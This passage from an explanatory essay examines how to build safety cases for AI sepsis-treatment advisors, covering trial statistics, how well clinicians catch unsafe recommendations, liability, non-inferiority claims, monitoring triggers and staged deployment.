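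A harm that affects 3 in 1,000 patients is therefore still compatible with observing no cases. If hospitals then used the policy for 100,000 patients, it could harm 300 of them. In a trial of 1,000 patients with two equal groups, only 500 follow the policy, so if none of them is harmed, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 0.6%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 patients to follow the policy without any cases.

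The bound is much weaker for individual recommendations. A trial of the AI Clinician in 1,000 patients would supply about 24 decisions per state. Even if none of the 24 caused harm and all came from different patients, the true rate of harm for that state could be nearly 12%.

These calculations also assume that someone can recognise the harm when it happens. A doctor may be able to link a sudden collapse to a dose change a few minutes earlier, but researchers can detect the few extra deaths caused by slightly too much fluid only by comparing death rates between large groups. For harms too rare to show up in a trial, developers have to rely on limits set in advance and on monitoring during use.

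### Someone still has to choose the outcome

A trial removes the need to know the right dose for each patient, but its designers still have to decide what counts as doing better. ARISE FLUIDS measured days alive and out of hospital. An intensive-care doctor commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal called this choice problematic because it "hides" the higher death rate in the early-vasopressor group, although that difference was not statistically significant. VASSPR's main outcome is death within 28 days, which would reveal such a difference but doesn't measure how survivors fare afterwards. Its most important secondary outcome is days without dialysis up to day 28, with death scored as −1.

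The choice of outcome can determine which treatment looks better. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients survive under usual care, and the survivors spend an average of 76 of the first 90 days at home. Under a new policy, 82 survive, but they are weaker and average 72 days at home. If each death counts as zero days at home, usual care averages 60.8 days per patient and the new policy averages 59.0. The new policy is therefore better if the trial measures deaths and worse if it measures days at home, and a larger trial would confirm both results.

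## Can a clinician's judgement stand in for the missing specification?

No trial can check every recommendation in advance, so developers of sepsis systems usually leave the final decision to a doctor. A good argument for this is that the doctor at the bedside knows things the record omits and can reject any recommendation that ignores them. The system then doesn't have to be right every time, because a wrong recommendation can harm a patient only if the doctor accepts it.

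Doctors can also recognise a terrible dose without knowing the best one. They might reject a dose because of signs that nobody could have written into a rule, and they would then be supplying the missing part of the specification one patient at a time.

This argument assumes that doctors can recognise an unsafe recommendation. Some doses are obviously wrong, but experts disagree about many others. Doctors also make some of the same choices. A doctor who mistakenly leaves very low blood pressure untreated, as some may have done in the records that Festor and colleagues examined, is unlikely to object when a system recommends the same.

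### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how well doctors catch unsafe advice. They recruited 38 intensive-care doctors, who each treated six simulated patients with sepsis at Imperial College London. The room had a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each case had four steps:

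1. The doctor assessed the patient and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour.
2. The doctor rated their own confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion.
3. A screen showed the doses that an AI system supposedly recommended, with explanations.
4. The doctor answered the same questions again, and said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

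The researchers had made up the recommendations, so the results are about doctors, not the AI Clinician. Each doctor was shown six recommendations. Four were safe, and the other two were for far too little or far too much of one or both treatments. The doctors believed the system was real and had done well on past records, but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases where doctors let the advice stand and asked for a senior opinion. Counting these cases as successes assumes that a senior doctor is available and would reject the advice. This assumption matters more for junior doctors, who asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors.

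The 83% is encouraging, but it depends on what counted as unsafe. Festor and colleagues designed the unsafe recommendations so that most clinicians would find them inappropriate, and had independent specialists confirm this, so the experiment measured how often a doctor rejects advice that most colleagues would also reject. It could not show whether doctors recognise when a dose that looks ordinary is harmful, or when an unusual dose is better. Festor and colleagues accept that the extreme doses may have made the success rate too high. They also describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system does better than doctors on average but gives no reasons, and its users have to work out which of its unexpected recommendations are good and which are dangerous.

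When errors are less obvious, doctors may do much worse. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem, an example of automation bias in a task that has a right answer.

The simulation was also easier than real work in some ways. The doctors had no time pressure or other patients, and a third of the recommendations were unsafe. A doctor who sees one bad recommendation in fifty may be less alert. But a doctor on a real ward can watch how the patient responds, which the simulation did not allow.

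In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made three scripted attempts to talk the doctor out of stopping the recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave way. Two cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they show that other staff can weaken a doctor's check as well as strengthen it.

### Committing to a dose first

Because the doctors chose a dose before they saw the system's, the researchers could measure how far the advice moved them. The usual formula is

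$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

The influence score measures how far a doctor moves towards a recommended dose, from 0 if the doctor ignores the advice to 1 if the doctor adopts it completely. A doctor who starts at 100 millilitres an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 scores 0.25. The score does not measure whether the change was good, and it becomes unstable when the recommended dose is close to the doctor's initial dose.

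Doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. The influence score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, although fluid doses moved less after unsafe advice (40 millilitres an hour, against 80 after safe advice). A doctor can therefore refuse to let a machine give an unsafe dose and still move their own prescription towards it. The doctors whose prescriptions moved most tended to ask for a second opinion, which would have helped if they had received one.

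Doctors also disagreed about the initial dose when they had identical information. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 19 doctors whose eye movements could be recorded. On average, a doctor's first fluid dose was 217 millilitres an hour away from the group's mean, though a few outliers probably account for much of this. In the 2022 safety study of the AI Clinician, the top fluid band started at 240 millilitres an hour. The average disagreement was therefore nearly as large as the gap between giving no fluid and giving a dose in the system's top band.

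These 19 doctors took an average of 5.4 minutes per case. Repeating that for every four-hour step would take about 32 minutes per patient per day. Committing to a dose first would add less than that, because the 5.4 minutes includes an assessment that doctors would partly do anyway and questions that only researchers need answered.

Hospitals can collect the same information without taking up doctors' time by running a system in shadow mode, in which the staff on duty don't see its recommendations. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* sets out a plan to compare doctors' actual decisions with the AI Clinician's in this way. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the planned next stage, which was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units. Shadow mode shows how often doctors and the system disagree, but it cannot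 show what doctors do when they learn of a disagreement.

### Explanations and where doctors look

Developers often hope that explanations will help doctors catch bad advice. For instance, a doctor who learns that a system based its dose on a faulty reading should reject the dose.

The 2023 study by Nagendran and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI recommendation changes what doctors prescribe. On a computer, 86 intensive-care doctors each chose doses for 16 patients. For each patient, they saw either no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most. Compared with no advice, the AI recommendation shifted fluid doses by 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and by 85 with one. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation.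 The explanation made no measurable difference, and doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the advice more closely.

This does not settle whether explanations improve safety, because an explanation could help by making doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, with no change on average. The 2024 eye-tracking study is closer to the point. Its doctors saw four kinds of explanation at once:

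- how much better the system rated its chosen dose than the alternatives
- the change in short-term mortality that it predicted
- the five measurements that mattered most
- the three past patients who had most influenced its training

The doctors looked at the AI screen much more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommended doses. Each type of explanation got an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. That difference could be due to chance, though Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. The doctors also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice. They seem to have noticed that the dose was strange and rejected it without investigating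 why the system had recommended it.

That is a sensible way to deal with an absurd dose, but it won't work for a dose that looks reasonable. Festor and colleagues compare the unsafe recommendations in their study to the false statements that large language models sometimes make, because both come without warning and are presented as confidently as correct answers. A fluent explanation may make this worse. The language-model policy that Pei and colleagues built writes its explanation after choosing a dose, so a doctor could find the explanation convincing even if the dose is wrong.

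### Advice on complex cases

Extreme doses are easier to judge than cases in which the evidence conflicts or the patient has several illnesses. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied these harder cases in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They first evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. Its recommendations improved on the original decisions overall, but were significantly worse in complex cases.

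They then gave six complex decisions to 228 American critical-care physicians, who received one of three types of advice from the system. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, but would have chosen it in only 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. Those who received a less prescriptive type of advice chose it in 42.9%. Sivaraman and colleagues think a poor recommendation probably helped by prompting physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

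This is the best evidence for oversight, because the physicians improved on bad advice in the kind of case where a specification is hardest to write. However, the 56.3% is compared with the result of obeying the system, so it does not show that the physicians did better than they would have without advice. They also missed the optimal treatment in nearly half of their decisions. The figures are reliable only if "optimal" was defined correctly, which is difficult for patients whose evidence conflicts.

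Doctors may also be most open to advice in the cases where the system is weakest. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), three physicians and two other practitioners discussed a sepsis case. They were sceptical about using AI for routine steps such as the first fluids, but more receptive to it for complex decisions such as choosing a vasopressor. Five people can only illustrate the risk. Doctors understandably want help with hard decisions, but they would then be seeking the advice they are least able to check.

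### The clinician as a safety barrier

In a safety case, engineers can treat the clinician as a barrier between a bad recommendation and the patient. The safety case by Jia and colleagues lists clinicians and their training among its six barriers against sudden dose changes. Engineers need to know how often such a barrier fails, just as they do for a pump's alarm. Festor and colleagues did not measure this when they assessed the AI Clinician in 2022. They wrote that researchers still had to assess the tool in clinical use, and that clinicians' willingness to act on its advice might depend on its design and explanations.

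The 2025 simulation gives a first estimate of how well doctors would filter out unsafe recommendations. If 2% of a system's recommendations were unsafe, close to the 1.9% for the retrained AI Clinician, there would be 20 unsafe ones in every 1,000. Doctors who stopped 83% of these would let about 3 through, but they would also stop about 284 of the 980 safe ones. Only one in 18 of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe, so they would get little practice at recognising real danger.

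The estimate is much worse if some of the errors are subtle. If doctors could not tell a subtle error from safe advice, they would presumably stop it as often as they stop safe advice, which is 29% of the time. If 10 of the 20 errors were extreme and 10 were subtle, about 9 would get through.

A program could also catch many extreme doses, using hard limits like those described earlier. The doctor adds the ability to catch errors that depend on context. The simulation tested this to some extent. One of its patients had infected and leaky heart valves, and an unsafe recommendation would have greatly increased the vasopressor although blood pressure was already high. But a single success rate for all unsafe advice does not separate the errors only a person could catch from those a simple rule would have blocked.

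Engineers can multiply the failure rates of two barriers to estimate how often both fail, but only if the failures are independent. If a doctor and a nurse each missed 17% of unsafe recommendations independently, both would miss about 3%. Their mistakes would not be independent if the nurse relied on the same chart as the doctor, or if one of them persuaded the other.

### Burton's dilemma and selective review

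Burton and colleagues argue that an advisory system becomes less useful if the doctor forms an independent opinion about the right treatment. But if the doctor accepts the recommendation blindly, the system is no longer advisory and the doctor is no safeguard. They worry that busy clinicians will drift into blind acceptance. Habli and colleagues add that engineers cannot assure the software in isolation, because the clinician is now part of what they are assuring.

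The first half of the dilemma is too pessimistic. A second opinion can be valuable to someone who already has a view, and in the Imperial simulation doctors wanted one in 40% of cases before they had seen any advice. Many physicians in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues also fit neither half, since they neither ignored nor accepted the recommendation, but apparently used it as a reason to think again.

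Selective review is a possible solution. Doctors would save time by examining only some recommendations closely, but it would be difficult to choose which ones.

The system could flag a recommendation for a doctor to review when its confidence is low. This would help with patients unlike any in the training data. But if thousands of records share the same confounding, the system can assign very high confidence to a wrong dose, and the doctor would never review it.

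The hospital could instead require review for complex cases, where the system did worse on past records. Doctors would then concentrate on the patients who most need them. But someone has to define "complex" from the recorded data, and a case can be complex because of something nobody recorded. Confounding can also bias estimates of how well the system does in the simpler cases.

A third approach is for the doctor to choose a dose first and review the case only if the system's dose is very different. Each patient then gets an independent human opinion, but the doctor saves little time. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues object in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024) that this approach avoids the dilemma only when the doctor and the system agree. When they disagree, the doctor still has to decide whether to trust their own judgement or the system's.

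How much this matters depends on how well doctors can tell good disagreements from bad ones. Suppose that they disagree with the system on 25 decisions, and that the system's dose is better in 15 and worse in 10, by the same amount each time. If the doctor accepts a share $a$ of the better doses and a share $b$ of the worse ones, the net number of improved decisions is

$$15a - 10b$$

A doctor who never changes a dose gains nothing, one who always follows the advice gains 5, and one with perfect judgement gains 15. A doctor who lets safe and unsafe advice stand at the rates found in the Imperial study (71% and 17%) gains about 9. But if experts cannot tell which dose is better, the doctor may do no better than tossing a coin, in which case the gain falls to 2.5, less than from always following the advice.

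Selective review therefore avoids the dilemma for errors that a doctor can recognise on a second look, such as forgetting to treat low blood pressure, but not for disagreements about the best dose, where the specification gap is widest. The example also assumes that the system is right more often than wrong when it disagrees with the doctor, which nobody has established for sepsis.

Medical Protection (2025), which indemnifies health professionals, argues in an opinion article about dentistry that human oversight will not always be the gold standard of safety and may need to be redesigned. This could be right for tasks where researchers can count errors and show that the human check causes more than it prevents. In complex sepsis cases, however, the physicians did far better than the system whose advice they were checking.

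### The responsibility gap

Burton and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision to a doctor only partly settles who is responsible if the patient is harmed. They use two conditions for moral responsibility that go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that a person had enough control over an action for it to reflect their intentions. The epistemic condition requires that the person understood the action and its likely consequences, or was at fault for not understanding them. A responsibility gap arises when people helped to cause a harm but none of them meets both conditions well enough to deserve the blame.

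Habli and colleagues accept that a doctor using the AI Clinician meets both conditions for the final choice, but they say this account is incomplete. The doctor cannot change how the system interprets the data or be sure that its conclusions reflect what a clinician would want, and has little idea how it arrived at a particular dose. The developers could not completely specify the intended behaviour, and they aren't there when the doctor uses the system. Habli and colleagues want judgements of accountability to include developers and safety engineers, but concede that nobody involved fully meets the traditional conditions.

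Doctors have always relied on things they don't fully understand. Few could explain how a laboratory analyser measures lactate, but they are still responsible for acting on the result. They have good grounds for trusting the analyser because someone has checked it against samples with known values. A doctor using a sepsis system, however, may not know how it works or how often it is wrong for patients like the one being treated. Better evidence about its errors would narrow the responsibility gap more than a detailed account of its calculations would.

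### Liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians may become "liability sinks", who absorb the legal consequences of advice that they had little power to shape. Under the NHS guidance they cite, a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. They compare this with Tesla collisions in which Autopilot handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

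Their argument is partly about which defendant is easiest to sue in England. To win a product liability claim against the developer, a patient has to identify and prove a defect in an opaque system, which is slow and expensive. When they wrote, the law also appeared not to treat software supplied without hardware as a product. A negligence claim against the doctor is simpler. The doctor could try to recover some of the money from the developer, but would face the same difficulty in proving fault, and the contract may rule out such a claim.

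Hospitals in England usually pay the compensation when a doctor is negligent, because employers are liable for their staff's negligence. But a court must first find the doctor at fault, and the 2023 article *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that a lawsuit can harm a doctor professionally and personally even if someone else pays. It adds that developers who never pay for bad advice have little incentive to improve their systems beyond what is needed to sell them.

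Another reply is that the doctor should bear the responsibility, because the doctor makes the final decision and can always say no. This is convincing for the absurd doses in the Imperial simulation. If a doctor approved a huge increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high, few people would blame only the software. It is much less convincing when the system recommends slightly too much fluid and reasonable doctors would have disagreed about the dose.

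Liability can also change how well the doctor works as a barrier. Doctors who expect blame for following unusual advice have a reason to reject all of it, even when it would help. Lawton and colleagues expect that many will turn the system off. If hospitals started to question doctors who overrode the system, doctors would instead have a reason to accept its advice. The doctors in the simulation faced neither blame for following the system nor questions for overriding it, so the 83% and 29% figures might both be different on a real ward.

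Lawton and colleagues discuss insurance schemes in which clinicians and developers would share the risk. They would also like to change what the system does. It could predict the outcome of each option instead of recommending a treatment, and leave the doctor and patient to choose. The University of York's *Doctor Says No* (2024) describes 63 simulated consultations, about starting insulin or having a caesarean, that compared the standard arrangement with several such alternatives. The researchers were still analysing the results at the time. They had also asked other clinicians to judge whether a body of doctors would consider the decisions reasonable, a standard they can apply even when nobody knows the right answer.

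Predictions would give the doctor a more active role, but they may not lead to better decisions in sepsis. Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians did worse with less prescriptive advice, though that advice may have differed from what Lawton and colleagues have in mind. Showing a doctor the risk of death under each of 25 dose combinations also requires the same counterfactual estimates as recommending one of them, so confounding distorts the predictions as well as the recommendations.

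## What can a safety case claim while the specification stays incomplete?

Nobody can show that a sepsis system always recommends the correct vasopressor dose, because nobody can specify the correct dose for every patient. The safety case therefore needs a weaker top claim that evidence could support or refute. Engineers can claim that the risk is controlled, as Jia and colleagues did, or that patients do no worse with the system than with a stated alternative.

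### No worse than what?

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments and used them to develop reusable patterns for AI safety cases. One pattern is for systems that have no ground truth, meaning no reliable set of right answers to test against. Developers of such systems argue about marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what people already face, and typically claim that the system is "no worse than baseline".

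Engineers therefore generalise from a sample of patients instead of deducing safety from the parts of the system. Their conclusion is only as good as the match between that sample and later patients.

The statistical method for such claims is non-inferiority testing. Let $p_S$ be the death rate with the system and $p_U$ the death rate under usual care. The developers choose a margin $\delta$ in advance and claim that

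$$p_S - p_U < \delta$$

A trial supports a "no worse" claim if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below the margin $\delta$. Finding no significant difference is not enough. ARISE FLUIDS found no significant difference in deaths, but its confidence interval included a rise in mortality from 14.4% to about 22% with early vasopressors, so it could not support a "no worse" claim with a margin much below 8 percentage points.

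A smaller margin requires a larger trial. If 15% of patients die with or without the system, a trial needs about 1,600 patients to have an 80% chance of meeting a margin of 5 points, about 10,000 for 2 points and about 40,000 for 1 point. Choosing a margin of 2 points also means accepting a risk of almost 20 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, which would be hard to justify unless the system brought some other benefit, such as faster treatment at night.

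Lee and colleagues point out that the baseline itself has often never been certified as safe, which is true of usual care in sepsis. They also mention safety cases that rely on a comparator without an explicit threshold. The requirement that sudden dose changes be "close to clinician practice" had the same flaw, since it did not define "close".

The comparator should also stay the same when the software changes. If each new version is allowed to raise mortality by up to 2 points over the last, five updates could add nearly 10 points even though every version passed its test.

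Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about comparisons. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (version 1.1, July 2026), York's companion to AMLAS, they warn that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from a conventional one, so a direct comparison may not be a good test. The top claim in SACE is that the system is "sufficiently safe", but users have to define that term themselves.

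In a consultation on self-driving cars, the UK Law Commission asked whether a car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. For sepsis, the choice might be between comparing a system with a careful specialist and comparing it with the average doctor on a night shift, and a system could meet one standard but not the other.

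Hawkins and colleagues also describe a proposal to judge a car in specific scenarios instead of on its average performance, so that the risk is shared more fairly. The same approach would catch the policy in the earlier example that lowered mortality overall but raised it to 35% for one patient in 20. However, to test a 5-point margin in that group alone, at the same 15% death rate, a trial would have to enrol about 32,000 patients to find 1,600 who belong to the group.

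### How much confidence the evidence deserves

A safety argument for a sepsis system might include the claim that doctors stop most unsafe recommendations, with the 83% figure from the Imperial simulation as evidence. Engineers would use a separate confidence argument to assess how far to trust that figure, given that the simulation used extreme doses. Keeping the two arguments separate lets a reader see both the claim and the reasons to doubt it.

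In SACE, engineers mark each place that needs such an argument as an assurance claim point. One is attached to the list of hazardous scenarios. The engineers must argue that the list is complete enough, as well as that they have dealt with every scenario on it. To support the claim that it is complete enough, they show that they analysed each decision the system makes and how the system interacts with its surroundings, and that they checked the result through independent review or simulation.

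A hazardous scenario in SACE combines what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision. In one example from the guidance, an insulin pump is monitoring a patient, the patient's blood sugar rises, and the pump keeps the infusion rate the same. A sepsis team could write a similar scenario in which blood pressure falls below 55 and the system recommends no treatment. Writing one for a pressure of 63 would be much harder, because doctors may disagree about whether leaving the dose unchanged is hazardous. The team would have to acknowledge this disagreement in the confidence argument for its list of hazardous scenarios.

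Version 1.1 mainly revises the verification stage. Engineers write a plan explaining why their tests are sufficient, and keep a log to show that they ran the tests properly. If they prove a property mathematically, they must also argue that it captures the intent of the safety requirement. The AI Clinician's policy table is easy to check, so almost all the doubt would be about whether they had proved the right property.

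In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) start from the sources of uncertainty in safety arguments for AI. They propose extending conventional methods and combining the extensions in one framework, which they say "may go some way" to closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems. Their caution is appropriate for sepsis treatment, because more evidence will not settle which outcomes matter most.

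### Assumptions and warning signals

Every claim about a sepsis system depends on assumptions about how the hospital works. One way to make them explicit is a safety contract, which Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes as

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

The contract requires the system's output $M(i)$ to satisfy the guarantees $G$ for every input $i$ that satisfies the assumptions $A$. The guarantees can be limits on behaviour, so nobody needs to specify the best output. If an assumption is false, the output may not satisfy $G$.

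Engineers usually can't prove this for every input, so they measure how often the system breaks a guarantee:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{inputs that meet } A \text{ but break } G}{\text{inputs that meet } A}$$

Suppose the guarantee is that the retrained AI Clinician never recommends any of the four dangerous combinations. Its measured $\lambda$ is about 1.9%, so the system would meet a requirement to keep the guarantee 98% of the time but not 99%. Burton also allows for limits on consecutive errors. Such limits are useful in sepsis because several hours of untreated low blood pressure are worse than one brief lapse.

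Burton developed the method with supervised learning in mind and cautions that a measured failure rate depends on the mix of inputs. The same software could fail to meet its guarantee more often in a hospital with sicker patients.

A sepsis team could pair each assumption with a signal that would show it to be false. The table gives three invented examples.

| Assumption | Signal that it is false | Response |
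|---|---|---|
| Staff measure lactate about as often as in the hospitals that supplied the training data | The median gap between tests grows by half | Withhold advice for patients without a recent result |
| The record shows the dose the patient is getting | The pump's log and the chart disagree in more than 1% of hours | Suspend advice until someone finds the cause |
| Doctors form their own view before accepting advice | Doctors accept nearly every recommendation within seconds | Require doctors to enter their own dose first |

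SACE has a similar arrangement, called the reduced operating domain, in which a system does less when conditions are worse. In one example, an insulin pump that loses contact with the patient's electronic record is not allowed to change the infusion rate until the connection returns or a health professional steps in.

Some assumptions can fail without producing a signal that monitoring would detect. One is that confounding has not distorted an off-policy evaluation, because routine monitoring of the same records cannot reveal this distortion. Engineers should list this assumption as a doubt, since calling it monitored would be misleading.

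### Requirements drawn from practice

Engineers can also find requirements by studying how staff work. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a project on infusion devices in intensive care. The researchers studied the whole clinical system instead of the pump alone. They used four scenarios with different levels of automation to explore how the people involved saw risk, handovers and the investigation of accidents.

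The project used three methods to analyse safety. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method maps how tasks depend on each other, so analysts can see how ordinary variation in one affects the rest. With the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, analysts break a task into steps and look for the errors a person could make at each. The third method was NHS Digital's SMART approach. The project ended with six recommendations for developers, healthcare providers and regulators.

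University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* gives some of the requirements that such work can produce for an autonomous infusion pump, all of which can be written without knowing the right dose. Clinicians need to be able to override the pump because they feel responsible for their patients. They need to keep practising their core skills in case the pump fails and they have to take over. They also need training about over-reliance, and alerts that show what the pump is doing without overwhelming them.

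Some of the requirements are not ready for testing. One is that clinicians "need to be able to build trust in AI", which doesn't specify anything a tester could measure. More trust could even be dangerous if it led to automation bias. The University of York recommends interviews and simulations as one way to find and check requirements, but warns against relying on them alone.

Studying practice is useful partly because staff often work differently from the written procedure. For example, a procedure for replacing a nearly empty noradrenaline syringe might describe stopping one pump and starting another, but the drug wears off so fast that nurses may run both pumps for a few minutes to avoid a drop in blood pressure. A system that adds the two rates would calculate that the dose had doubled and might recommend reducing it. An engineer would probably miss this hazard by reading only the procedure,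 but after watching a few syringe changes could write a checkable requirement that the system must not count the overlap as a higher dose.

Observation is most useful for finding hazards in handovers, alarms, equipment and records, which developers working only from a database can easily overlook. It cannot show which of two ordinary doses is better.

### Revising the case during use

A dynamic safety case changes as hospitals use the system and learn more about it, whereas a conventional one may stay the same until someone changes the design. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) gives one reason it is difficult to keep a safety case up to date. Traditional approaches often separate evidence gathered during development from evidence gathered during use, which makes the argument hard to maintain as a system evolves.

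Lee and colleagues discuss a proposal by Cârlan and colleagues to link each claim to live measurements, called Safety Performance Indicators. When a measurement crosses its limit, engineers can see which claim has lost support. Lee and colleagues also warn that a developer may not control every change to a system. If a sepsis system used a language model hosted by another company, that company could update the model without telling the hospital, and the old test results might no longer apply.

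SACE's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but its guidance covers only work done before release. During that work, engineers return to earlier stages whenever they find a new hazard. Anyone who uses SACE for a sepsis system therefore needs another method for keeping the safety case up to date after release.

Suppose nurses report that the system recommends more vasopressor whenever a patient lies on the blood-pressure line and makes the reading drop. The engineers would add this hazard to the safety case and search past records for similar readings. They would write a requirement, perhaps that the system ignore a sudden drop until a second reading confirms it, and test whether this delays treatment in real emergencies. They would also flag any earlier evidence that the change makes unreliable. Regulators have rules on changing a deployed model,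 but a hospital can stop using the advice immediately.

### A worked claim about vasopressor doses

Evidence could support the claim that "for adults with septic shock in the named intensive-care units, care with the system's vasopressor advice is no less safe than usual care in the same units". This could replace the claim a developer might start with, that "the system recommends the correct vasopressor dose". The three subclaims below define "no less safe", using invented numbers.

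| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system never displays a dose that its hard limits forbid | A program checks every dose against the limits, and engineers replay past records, including faulty ones |
| Doctors who see the advice prescribe unsafe doses at most 1 percentage point more often than doctors who do not | A simulation with a control group, in which specialists judge the doses without knowing which doctors saw advice |
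| Mortality at 90 days is less than 2 percentage points higher with the advice | A randomised trial of about 10,000 patients |

The stated doubt concerns the second subclaim. Doctors might follow advice to give a dose that is slightly too low, and the specialists might not recognise that dose as unsafe. The trial would detect this only if it affected average mortality.

The monitoring trigger addresses that doubt. Suppose that under usual care, 3% of patients spend at least an hour with a blood pressure below 55 after a dosing decision. The hospital would count such patients in each successive block of 260 patients and suspend the advice if the count reached 13. If the true rate stayed at 3%, about one block in 20 would cause a false alarm. If it doubled to 6%, each block would have about an 80% chance of setting off the trigger. The trigger would not detect doses that were slightly too high,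 so the hospital would need a separate trigger for those.

The new claim covers less than the old one. It does not tell a doctor whether to accept the advice for a particular patient.

### Evidence from a staged release

The University of York recommends introducing AI gradually, starting in low-risk areas. Septic shock has no low-risk area, but a hospital could begin when senior doctors are present, with patients on small, stable doses.

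The first stage, called silent running or shadow mode, tests the hard limits on live data and checks whether the assumptions about lactate tests and pump records hold. It also supplies the baseline for the trigger. With a thousand patients, a measured baseline of 3% would be consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 4%. If the true rate were 4%, about a quarter of the blocks would cause a false alarm, so the hospital might want a longer silent stage. This stage cannot test the second or third subclaim, because the advice has not yet influenced anyone. At this point the developers can claim only that the system runs as designed and stays within its limits.

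In the second stage, after the simulation has given acceptable results, the system advises doctors in a few units. Doctors enter their own dose before seeing the advice, as they did in the Imperial simulation. The evidence at this stage could support a claim that the risk is controlled under close supervision, but a few hundred patients are too few to show that mortality is within the margin.

The third stage is wider use, which can produce evidence about deaths only if the rollout provides a comparison group. If all the hospitals switch the system on at once and mortality falls, the cause might be a new antibiotic policy or a mild winter. Hospitals can provide a comparison group by adopting the system in random order, or by switching it on and off by month as the VASSPR hospitals did with their dose thresholds. Researchers would need more than 10,000 patients, because patients in the same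 hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The developers could make the full comparative claim only after this stage.

Before each stage begins, the developers should write down the conditions for moving to the next one. Otherwise they may be tempted to lower the standard after seeing the results.

### What researchers have tried in clinical settings

Researchers have so far tried parts of this approach separately. The sepsis safety case by Jia and colleagues and the AMLAS work on the AI Clinician relied on past records. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Safety of the AI clinician demonstrator project report* summarises a simulation experiment. The SAM project studied intensive care itself, using scenarios about autonomous infusion.

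The newer general methods are further from clinical use. The insulin-pump examples in SACE are illustrations, and the case study by Lee and colleagues is a government system for evaluating tenders. The plans to run the AI Clinician in shadow mode and then at the bedside come closest to a staged release. None of these projects has tested a complete dynamic safety case for sepsis treatment on patients.

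### Poor baselines, guesswork and late warnings

Comparative claims can entrench poor practice. In the AI Clinician's records, doctors left very low blood pressure essentially untreated 54% of the time, and some of those decisions were probably mistakes. A system that did the same 50% of the time would still beat the doctors. Hard limits work well when people can name the danger, because they apply however badly the comparator performs. Developers can also choose hospitals with good results as the comparator and update the standard as care improves, provided it never becomes less strict.

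These measures don't help much with ordinary doses. If every hospital gives slightly too much fluid, a system that does the same will pass. The system could also make doctors' choices more alike, leaving researchers with fewer differences to learn from.

Judgements of confidence may be arbitrary. One assessor might be 90% confident in each of the three subclaims and another 80%. If the doubts are independent, the first is 73% confident that all three are true and the second only 51%. A small difference in opinion could therefore decide whether a hospital uses the system.

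Engineers can avoid false precision by listing specific doubts and the evidence that would reduce each one, instead of multiplying percentages. They can also test the assessors by asking each one, before silent running starts, to predict how often the system will hit its hard limits or disagree with doctors. They could then give more weight to the assessors who predicted more accurately. This would not show who is right about long-term deaths, but it is better than treating every opinion as equally reliable.

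The objection that monitoring detects harm only after it has happened is harder to answer. Suppose the system raises mortality from 15% to 17% in a hospital that treats 500 patients with septic shock a year. The hospital would need to observe about 2,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, even if it knew the old rate exactly. That would take four years, during which the system would cause about 40 extra deaths.

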